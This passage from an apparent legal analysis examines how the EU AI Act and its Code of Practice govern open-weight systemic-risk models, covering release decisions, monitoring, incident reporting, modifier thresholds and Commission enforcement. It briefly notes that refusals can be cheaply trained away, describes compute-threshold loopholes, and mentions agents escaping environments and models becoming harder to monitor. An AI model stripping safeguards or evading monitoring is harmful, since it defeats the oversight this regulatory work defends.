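The reporting deadline is poorly suited to open-weight releases. The provider must send the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, so the report may arrive on the same day as the weights. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later. In that case, it must send an interim report with the justification and any major changes to the risk landscape, but this need not include the detailed test results. The Office could receive those results three weeks after the weights are published, when thousands of people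 may already have downloaded the model.

### The provider makes the release decision

No official has to approve a systemic-risk model before its provider publishes the weights. The AI Office can ask questions after the notification and read the framework. It can also read the Model Report if the provider shares it early. The Commission has powers to restrict a model, but the release goes ahead unless it uses them.

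The Commission gives informal advice. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, pointed to guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. A cautious provider would seek this advice, but it does not need the Commission's agreement.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a provider that has signed the Code may develop, release or use a model only if the provider itself has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute (2025) calls this a "go/no-go" decision.

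The Code also has rules on who manages risk inside the company. Executives such as the head of research may be responsible for the risks their work creates, while another executive, who does not run research or products, oversees how the company manages those risks. The board or a similar body supervises both. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities. The division can stop a product team from approving its own launch, but everyone involved still works for the company or sits on its board.

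### If the risk is unacceptable

A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it will soon become so, must not release the model as planned. It must restrict or stop the release as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

The requirement to look ahead is especially important for open weights, because the provider has to consider before publishing whether the risk will still be acceptable once others have improved the model.

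The Code also mentions adjusting the licence, withdrawing the model and recalling it, but none of these helps much once the weights are public.

In the example with three cyber tiers, the company has decided that tier 2 is acceptable only with filters and account bans. It could still:

- keep the weights private and sell access through a monitored API
- publish a smaller or differently trained model that stays below tier 2
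- hold back the weights until defenders have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit

The Code in effect requires the company not to publish this model's weights, at least for now, but it does not ban open release of systemic-risk models in general. The risk from a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, may well be acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards, in which case its provider can publish the weights.

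The result also depends on criteria the company wrote itself. A competitor that considered tier 2 acceptable without filters could publish a model with the same abilities. The AI Office could challenge the competitor's reasoning, probably after the release.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code must still assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55(1)(b), but the article does not expressly forbid a release when the remaining risk is too high. The provider could argue that it had done everything possible for an open model. This argument seems weak, because keeping the weights private is also a way to mitigate the risk, but no court has ruled on it.

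Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners because of the model's hacking abilities. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that other frontier developers may soon need to do the same to comply with the rules, which would make the most advanced models less open. That is plausible for models with comparable abilities, but Anthropic's choice doesn't show that the law required it.

### Who has signed

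In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and, according to TechInformed, called the rest of the Code "overreach". That makes 22 companies, fewer than the 26 signatories Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025. The Commission does not explain the difference on its page.

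Meta refused to sign any of the code of practice, even though the Commission had made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025). He also warned that the rules would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the companies that build on it, according to PPC Land.

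No Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list of signatories. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed. The Future of Life Institute lists published safety frameworks for Meta and xAI but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Those three may have internal procedures, but outsiders can't check them.

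Among the most important open-weight developers, Mistral has signed the Code, but Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have not. These three must still meet the Act's obligations if they place models with systemic risk on the EU market. Arab 48 reports that some Chinese developers received requests for information from the AI Office in August 2026.

### What signing changes

A signatory can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the Code. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and they can join a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

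Signing the Code does not guarantee that a provider complies with the Act, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But because the Commission treats the Code as its benchmark, companies that do not sign, such as Meta or DeepSeek, would probably have to explain why their methods are as good as the Code's.

The main disadvantage of signing the Code of Practice for an open-weight developer is Measure 4.2, which commits signatories not to publish a model whose risks they find unacceptable. Signatories must also give the AI Office the written reasoning behind their decision. A provider that hasn't signed has more room to argue about what the Act requires, but less assurance that the Commission will agree.

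### Too heavy for open developers, or too lenient?

Meta's complaint that the Code goes too far has some merit for open developers. They may earn little from a model they give away, yet they have to pay for the same evaluations as a company that sells access. They also can't use many of the safeguards that make a risky model acceptable. As a result, two companies with identical models could reach opposite release decisions because only one wants to publish the weights.

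The difference in treatment follows from a difference in risk, so it is hard to call unfair. Cost is a better objection, though the Code lets small and medium-sized companies write less detailed Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a free safety framework template that draws mainly on the Code.

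Some evidence also suggests that the measures are practical. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures, and at least 91% considered each one technically feasible. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. But the survey predates the final Code, and a technically feasible measure can still cost more than a small open developer can afford.

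*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies already do or promise voluntarily. Where the two overlap, the Code is less of a burden for those companies than for a developer that has never published a safety framework.

Other critics think the Code gives providers too much discretion. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) credit it with extensive measures against misuse, but argue that this discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents. The same concern applies to open releases. The provider writes the scenarios, sets the tiers, chooses the safety margin and decides whether its model passes, often while competitors are about to release their own. The law gives it little to measure these decisions against. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey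 (2025) describes systemic risk under the Act as a "flexible yet uncertain legal category".

Defenders of the Code can reply that the provider has to justify each of these choices in writing and normally has to let outsiders test the model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes the Code as a strong incentive for companies to adopt measurably safer practices. Fixed limits in the law could also become outdated quickly, whereas the AI Office can compare reports from many companies and press the careless ones to improve.

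This reply is convincing for closed models, because the provider can still fix a mistake that officials find in its report, but for open weights the check comes too late. The drafters could largely solve this by requiring the full Model Report several weeks before the weights become public. Even if officials couldn't block the release, they would have time to read the test results and object while only the provider has the weights.

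## What can be monitored once the weights are public

A provider that publishes its model's weights gives up control of the model but keeps its duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as the same model throughout its development, time on the market and use, and the provider of a systemic-risk model has to keep assessing and reducing the risks for that whole period. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that a provider's own later changes never create a new model, so releasing an improved version doesn't end its duties for the old one.

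These duties end when a provider switches off a closed model, but an open-weight model has no such end point. Samwald and colleagues define post-market monitoring in the Code as lasting until the model's "retirement" from the market. A developer could delete its upload and claim to have retired the model while copies remain on other sites. That claim looks weak because the model's use is part of its lifecycle under the guidelines, but neither the Code nor the guidelines specify when an open-weight provider may stop monitoring.

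### What the provider can still see

After release, information about a model comes mainly from model hubs, reports from outsiders and the provider's own servers. Hubs such as Hugging Face display download counts and list derivative models whose uploaders name the original.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Roughly how much interest the model attracts | Who downloaded it and why, and copies passed on elsewhere |
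| Derivative models on public hubs | Which modified versions people share, often with a description of the change | Versions that people keep private or upload without naming the original |
| Reports from users and researchers | Faults, misuse and newly discovered abilities | Anything that nobody notices or chooses to report |
| The provider's own hosted version | Requests and outputs, within the limits of privacy law | All use on other people's machines |

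A download count is a poor measure of use. One company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated test system may download it every night for a single developer.

The hosted version gives the most detail, but its users are probably unrepresentative, because someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid the one copy whose operator keeps logs for the developer. Other hosting companies may keep logs too, but the developer can see those only if the companies agree to share them.

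### What the Code asks for

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must do "appropriate" monitoring to find out whether a risk has become unacceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. If it offers products built on its own model, it must monitor the model in those products. It must also consider eleven example methods, though it doesn't have to use them all.

Many of the methods work well for open-weight models. A developer can pay people who find flaws, open an anonymous reporting channel, support academic research and set up public leaderboards. It can also watch software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. Outside researchers may learn more about an open-weight model than about a closed one, because they can examine it directly.

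Other methods, such as logging inputs and outputs, lose most of their usefulness. Collecting reports of breached use restrictions makes sense for a model with a restrictive licence, but Apache 2.0 does not restrict use. The last method, monitoring a model's hidden reasoning, is meant for models whose weights are not public.

The Code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model after release, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this. But evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards, so a developer that doesn't publish that version has to arrange private access to it.

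Signatories may not delay evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. The developer of a closed model may be able to fix a flaw in that time, before the public hears of it. With open weights, a fix doesn't reach existing copies, so the developer has a stronger case for the exception but can also abuse it more easily.

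### Where compliance becomes guesswork

Signatories must update the Model Report when their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. For their most capable models on the market, they must also send an updated version at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report.

It is hard to say what counts as a change in an open-weight model. In the example of the company that plans to publish its weights on 1 October 2027, its own file is unchanged by April 2028, but other developers have released hundreds of fine-tuned versions and better software for running the model as an agent. Samwald and colleagues give further training, additional tools and more computing power at run time as examples of how capabilities can change, and they don't limit these to changes that the provider makes.

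The sensible reading is that outsiders' improvements count, because they affect the risk in the same way as the company's own. On that reading, the company should repeat at least some of its tests with the new tools and the most popular derivatives, though how many derivatives to test is a matter of judgement. In the Code's glossary, "model" generally includes widely used versions and versions with few or no safeguards, but the glossary doesn't specify whether this covers versions made by outsiders.

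The company can make its guesses more systematic by deciding in advance what will prompt a new test. The Code already requires providers to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, which can be based on time, user access or available tools. For instance, a company could commit to testing any derivative that passes 100,000 downloads. This would miss a dangerous version that circulates privately, but the AI Office could at least check whether the company had followed its plan.

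The Model Report must also describe how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it. The provider of a closed model can base this description on its logs, but the provider of an open-weight model has to infer it from scattered evidence. Officials may find it hard to judge how careful that estimate is.

### What counts as a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident, which RGPD reproduces with Article 55, refers to AI systems, but the Commission applies it to models as well. It covers events that lead directly or indirectly to any of these harms:

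- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including the theft of weights. Downloading weights the provider has published is not theft, so for an open release this part of the rule matters mainly before publication and for any private versions.

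Misuse by third parties can also count as a serious incident. Recital 115 of the Act (European Union, 2024) refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model" and does not limit this to the provider's own use. The Code also covers cyberattacks in which the model was directly or indirectly involved. If a gang uses a private copy to break into a company's network and does serious damage, the provider has to report the attack once it learns of the model's role.

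The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and runs from when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
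| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Signatories must keep the records for at least five years. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The Code treats an incident as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. This test is hard to apply to open weights because, after an attack with a private copy, the attackers keep that copy even if the developer publishes a safer version and warns likely victims. The developer could call the incident resolved because it has done what it can. The AI Office could disagree because the risk remains, and expect a report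 every four weeks, perhaps for years.

The Freshfields law-firm briefing *EU AI Act unpacked 30* says the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to high-risk AI systems, not to the reporting duty for models. Model providers do have a template for their reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### How a provider would learn of harm

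The reporting deadlines are strict, but they start only when the provider learns that its model was involved in an incident. Suppose a gang uses a private copy of an open-weight model to hack a logistics company on 3 May 2028. The company can see that files were stolen and computers locked, but it probably can't tell which model the attackers used. In August the police seize one of the gang's servers and find the model's weights on it. They tell the provider on 1 September. The provider's first report is due on 6 September, four months after the attack.

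The developer would have met its deadline even if the police had never called, because a provider that doesn't know of an incident has nothing to report. Article 55 places duties on providers, not on police forces or victims, so the developer may depend on their goodwill to learn of an incident.

Samwald and colleagues require a signatory to look for incidents beyond those reported to it, in sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must also tell users, modifiers and other third parties how to report incidents to it or to the authorities. An open developer can do this easily by putting a contact address in the description that accompanies the weights, since many copies will include that description.

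A provider that learns of an attack may still be unable to report much about it. The full report should analyse the root cause, including the inputs the attackers used and the outputs that led to the harm. The provider of a closed model can find these in its logs, if it kept them, but the provider of an open-weight model has no such record when the attackers ran a private copy. The Code allows for this by asking for information "to the best of their knowledge" and letting the provider state what is missing.

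Other businesses won't necessarily fill the gap. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns of potential gaps when serious incidents occur in uses that the Act doesn't class as high-risk, or in systems built on models without systemic risk. A shop that runs an open model for customer service might notice a serious fault and never tell the developer.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

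Many of the copies in use will be modified, so it matters who is responsible for the changes. Under Recital 97, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't define when the person who modifies it becomes the provider. The European Commission considers them the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

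A downstream modifier may not know the original figure. If it can't reasonably estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute a fixed amount:

| Original model | The modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| Compute known or possible to estimate | A third of the original's compute |
| Compute unknown, systemic-risk model | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute unknown, other general-purpose model | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

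The two fixed amounts are a third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 if it isn't, so the limit is 100 times higher for modifying a systemic-risk model. Without a public list of these models, a modifier may not know which limit applies. For example, a company that can't estimate the compute behind Mistral Large 4 could train the model's 49 billion active parameters on about 11 trillion more tokens before becoming a provider if the original is a systemic-risk model, but on only about 110 billion if it isn't.

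A modifier that becomes a provider has to document its changes, have a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data, but it doesn't have to redo the original provider's paperwork. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. Those duties are harder to limit to the modification, because a tester has to run the whole model to find out how dangerous it has become.

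### Fine-tuning a 405-billion-parameter model

Suppose a company fine-tunes all the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on one billion tokens, a substantial amount of text for a specialised product. By the usual approximation, this takes:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

Training the original model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. The company has used about 1/5,000 of that third, which is too little to make it a provider. If it couldn't estimate the original model's compute, it would use the fixed threshold for systemic-risk models instead, and its compute would still be only about 1/1,400 of that threshold.

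The number of parameters is the same for the original training and the modification, so it cancels out and only the token counts need comparing. Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the company modifying it would need more than 5.2 trillion to become a provider, a scale at which hardly anyone fine-tunes.

### Further training of a smaller model

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. A company that continues its training becomes a provider once it has used about another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train on roughly 5 trillion tokens. It then has a provider's ordinary duties, except those lifted by the open-source exemption, if it qualifies.

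If the company keeps going, it appears to create a systemic-risk model after adding about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP:

3.3 × 10^24 + 6.7 × 10^24 = 10^25

The total has to exceed 10^25, so the company would have to go slightly further. This calculation assumes that the modifier must count the compute used to produce the weights it started from. The rule on existing weights in the annex to the guidelines supports this assumption. But the guidelines give no example of a modifier crossing the threshold this way, and their section on modified systemic-risk models covers only cases where the original model was already classified as posing systemic risk.

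The much better reading of the Act is that the company must count the original model's compute as well as its own 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, although no court has confirmed it. The company could argue otherwise from recital 109, which limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but those duties are separate from how the Act classifies the model. Counting only the added compute would also make the threshold easy to avoid. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another could add the same amount, leaving a model with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP that neither had to notify.

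Even this reading leaves a loophole. If seven unrelated companies improved DeepSeek-V3 in turn, each adding 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would reach 1.03 × 10^25. But each company would have added less than a third of the compute behind the model it received, so none would count as a provider under the rough test. Such a long chain is unlikely today, but it could become more realistic as developers spend more on further training.

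### Who answers for altered copies

Training away a model's refusals takes little compute compared with training the model. Someone who does this and uploads the result will normally be far below the one-third mark, so under the rough test they do not become a new provider, and nobody has to assess the risks of the altered version as such. The original provider has to foresee those risks.

The Commission's guidelines put duties on large-scale modifiers partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. The Code requires signatories to test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks and to consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't excuse itself by saying that the version it uploaded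 was safe.

Whoever uploads an altered version may be responsible for it, along with the original provider. The one-third test is only an indication of whether a change is significant. Removing the refusals from a model that could help with a cyberattack might well change its systemic risk significantly, so the Commission could treat the uploader as a provider in a particular case. The Commission has not said that it would, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* presents the one-third mark as a firm limit. The uploader may also be anonymous, or may never place the altered version on the EU market in the course of a business.

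CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that someone whose modification makes an AI system high-risk may become its provider. A firm that turned an open model into a tool for ranking job applicants could therefore take on a provider's duties. Anyone who uses an altered copy to commit a crime is still subject to criminal law.

A developer could try to share the burden by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests licence terms such as audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and compensation for fines, but warns that they could cause problems for open-source models. Those problems matter less for a systemic-risk model, which can't use the open-source exemption anyway. The terms might work with a company with an office and a legal department, but they are unlikely to deter someone who downloads the weights to misuse them.

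Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes risks stay fairly stable after release and roles are clearly divided. They are writing about AI agents, but altered open-weight models also fit both assumptions poorly. The original developer must foresee the changes, even though the person who makes them knows most about them.

### Why the bar is so high

The Commission thinks a modification should create a new provider only if it is big enough to justify new documentation and, for systemic-risk models, a new risk assessment. Its one-third rule is meant to identify those changes. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It made the threshold relative so that people who modify small models wouldn't face stricter treatment than those who modify large ones.

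A high threshold makes practical sense. Companies, universities and hobbyists often fine-tune open models, mostly for harmless purposes such as answering questions about a product or writing better Danish. With a low threshold, many of them would need a copyright policy and a training summary, and anyone fine-tuning a systemic-risk model would need a full safety assessment. Some would stop fine-tuning, and the AI Office would have to supervise the rest.

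The objection is that compute doesn't measure how dangerous a change is. A company that uses five trillion tokens to teach a model Danish becomes a provider, while someone who removes the model's safeguards with a tiny dataset doesn't. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, reports that small fine-tuning runs can also quickly change the capabilities of open-weight models.

The alternative is to look at what the modified model does. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, as well as indirect measures such as the compute and data used for the change. According to the European Commission (2025), the study belongs to a series that informed the guidelines, though it doesn't represent the Commission's position.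 The Commission chose compute, which a modifier can usually calculate before starting.

Testing behaviour would catch more of the dangerous changes, but somebody would have to test every modified model. A narrower rule seems more workable. The Commission could keep the one-third test and also count anyone as a provider if they publish, in the course of a business, a version of a systemic-risk model modified to remove its safeguards. This added rule would exclude ordinary fine-tuning. However, it would miss anonymous uploaders, and the Commission would need to protect researchers who build such versions to study them.

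## What the Commission can compel, and from whom

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to make providers of general-purpose models answer questions, open their models to testing, change or withdraw them, and pay fines. Article 88 reserves these powers for the Commission, so a national authority investigating a product built on an open-weight model can only ask the Commission to use them.

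The AI Office's FAQ describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If these don't settle the Office's concerns, it can use its formal powers.

Article 89 also lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider. A complaint doesn't establish a breach, but according to Mondaq, a well-supported one can give the Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry. The Act's definition of these companies refers to models supplied under "contractual relations", a term that presumably covers accepting an open licence. If so, a company that builds on a downloaded model can complain even if it has never dealt with the developer.

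### Questions, tests, orders and fines

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The information was insufficient, or the Office is investigating systemic risks |
| 93 | Request compliance, risk mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate, and mitigation requires an evaluation that raised serious concern |
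| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information requested, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission apparently can't search a model provider's offices, because Mondaq mentions interviews and inspections of premises only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Officials therefore depend on what the provider sends them, unless they test the model or a whistleblower contradicts the provider.

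Before it evaluates a model under Article 92, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how an evaluation works. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission must specify the access it wants and the deadline. It can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the hosting infrastructure, and for the means to inspect and change the system's state during testing. It can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, and it can set a minimum speed so that a slow connection doesn't hold up the tests. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers tried.

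The European Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the model's provider or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. The model's provider can object to an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" measures, but a provider that refuses can be fined. Before requesting a measure, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct. For an open-weight model, a useful commitment would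 be to delay publishing the weights until outside testers had finished.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Article 101 as adopted in 2024 has no lower maximum for small companies, so an open-weight developer with a turnover of €40 million could in theory be fined more than a third of its turnover. But the fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

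Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model, the same maximum as for any other breach. Mondaq gives these figures, but Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million, which is the maximum under Article 99(5) for false information about AI systems.

To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can see the evidence and gets at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be no more than 50 pages, plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine. A request for information or another investigative step restarts the five years, but the total can't normally exceed ten, not counting time spent in court.

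For example, if a company ends a breach on 1 March 2028 and the Commission does nothing, the time limit expires on 1 March 2033. A request for information on 1 March 2030 would extend it to 1 March 2035, and further steps could extend it to 1 March 2038 at the latest.

### Stopping a release before the upload

The Commission's most important power over an open release is to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, because a fine years later cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Under Article 5(3) of the procedural rules, these measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find that, on first examination (prima facie), the provider appears to have broken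 the Act.

Speed matters because a provider that expects an order can publish its weights in minutes. Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules, under which a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it. A provider could publish the weights during those days. The product rules let an authority act without waiting in urgent cases, and an interim order would presumably rely on that exception.

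Suppose a company notifies the Commission in March 2027 and plans to publish its model's weights on 1 October. In September, a whistleblower tells the AI Office that the company has tested only the version trained to refuse harmful requests, although it knows that anyone with the weights could train the refusals away. That looks like a breach of the duty to evaluate the model properly. If the Office also has evidence that the model could help people attack hospitals or power grids, the Commission could order the company to hold back the weights.

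The Commission's case would be weaker if the company had done every test and honestly concluded that the risk was acceptable. The model might be just as dangerous, but the breach would be harder to identify, since the Act sets no fixed limit on risk. The company could also cite the exemption for testing and development in Article 2(8), and no court has decided whether a provider's safety duties apply before release.

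The Commission's power to order interim measures may also be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the procedural rules under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which let it regulate evaluations and fining procedures but don't mention interim measures. Lawmakers did write such measures into the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability, so an interim order only does this sooner. That argument is reasonable, but I think the outcome is hard to predict.

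### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday, 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. The news coverage fits this date. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mondaq's date of 29 August is therefore too late. It may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post from that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

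In the requests, developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models on the market. Other questions concerned copyright and the public summary of training content. Mondaq reports that these went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary or taken part in informal talks. But Borak and Boursorama give the same number for both sets of questions combined, so it's unclear how many companies received each set.

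According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, although they can be fined for a misleading reply. For models, Article 91 doesn't distinguish "simple" requests from other requests, so a model provider would be unwise to treat the request as optional.

The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. On 9 October, the German news agency dpa reported that Virkkunen had confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and binding requests to several Chinese companies, which she apparently didn't name (Rhein-Zeitung, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). The Chinese recipients are especially relevant to open weights because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish some of the largest downloadable models and neither has signed the Code.

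According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient. The requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The developer of an open-weight model can answer that for its own computers, but everyone else who runs the model chooses their own environment.

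Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that all the companies had replied by 9 November and that the Office was analysing the answers (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). On 6 November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, including which models had caused them. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

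Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she described investigations as a possible next step. As of early December there was no known formal proceeding, compulsory evaluation or fine, although some newspapers had already used the word "investigating" in October.

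### Testing open and closed models

Before August 2026, European officials could test a closed model only if its developer let them. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. The Commission had by then held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

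Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers took effect.

Officials can test a published open-weight model without an offer of access or a legal decision, and the developer won't know what they try. They need suitable hardware, however. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Running the model takes more memory, but a public authority that can rent computers could do it.

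Even with the published weights, the Office would have to ask the provider for its training records, safety test results and any version it kept private. If the provider trained the model on the outputs of a larger unreleased one, the published weights wouldn't let testers examine that larger model.

Before its weights are published, an open-weight model is like a closed one, in that officials can examine it only if the provider offers access or the Commission requires it by a decision under Article 92. The AI Office should therefore use its formal power of access mainly before an open release, when an order can still keep the weights private.

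### What an order can still reach

The provider of an open-weight model can't fully carry out a recall order under Article 93. The Commission could hardly fine the provider for the part it can't carry out, but it could fine it for the breach that made the recall necessary.

An order under Article 93 could still have some effect, although the article applies only to providers. The Commission could ask hubs, hosting companies and businesses to cooperate but would need another legal basis to compel them.

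| Target | What the authorities could achieve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own upload | Order the provider to take it down | Copies elsewhere |
| The provider's hosted version | Order filters, restrictions or closure | Other companies' services |
| Later versions | Order more tests or safeguards before release | The old version |
| Other uploads on public hubs | Ask the hub to remove them | Renamed copies and hubs that refuse |
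| Cloud companies that host the model | Ask them to stop offering it | Hosts outside the EU and private servers |
| Products sold in the EU | National authorities can order changes or withdrawal if a product presents a risk | Products that nobody has linked to the model |
| Private copies | Nothing under the Commission's powers over models | All of them |

The Digital Services Act may help get weights removed from public hubs. It requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a host that knows of such content and leaves it up can become liable. Weights that a provider has supplied in breach of an order might count as illegal content, but this is untested. Weights uploaded by other people are a harder case, since the order wouldn't be addressed to those people.

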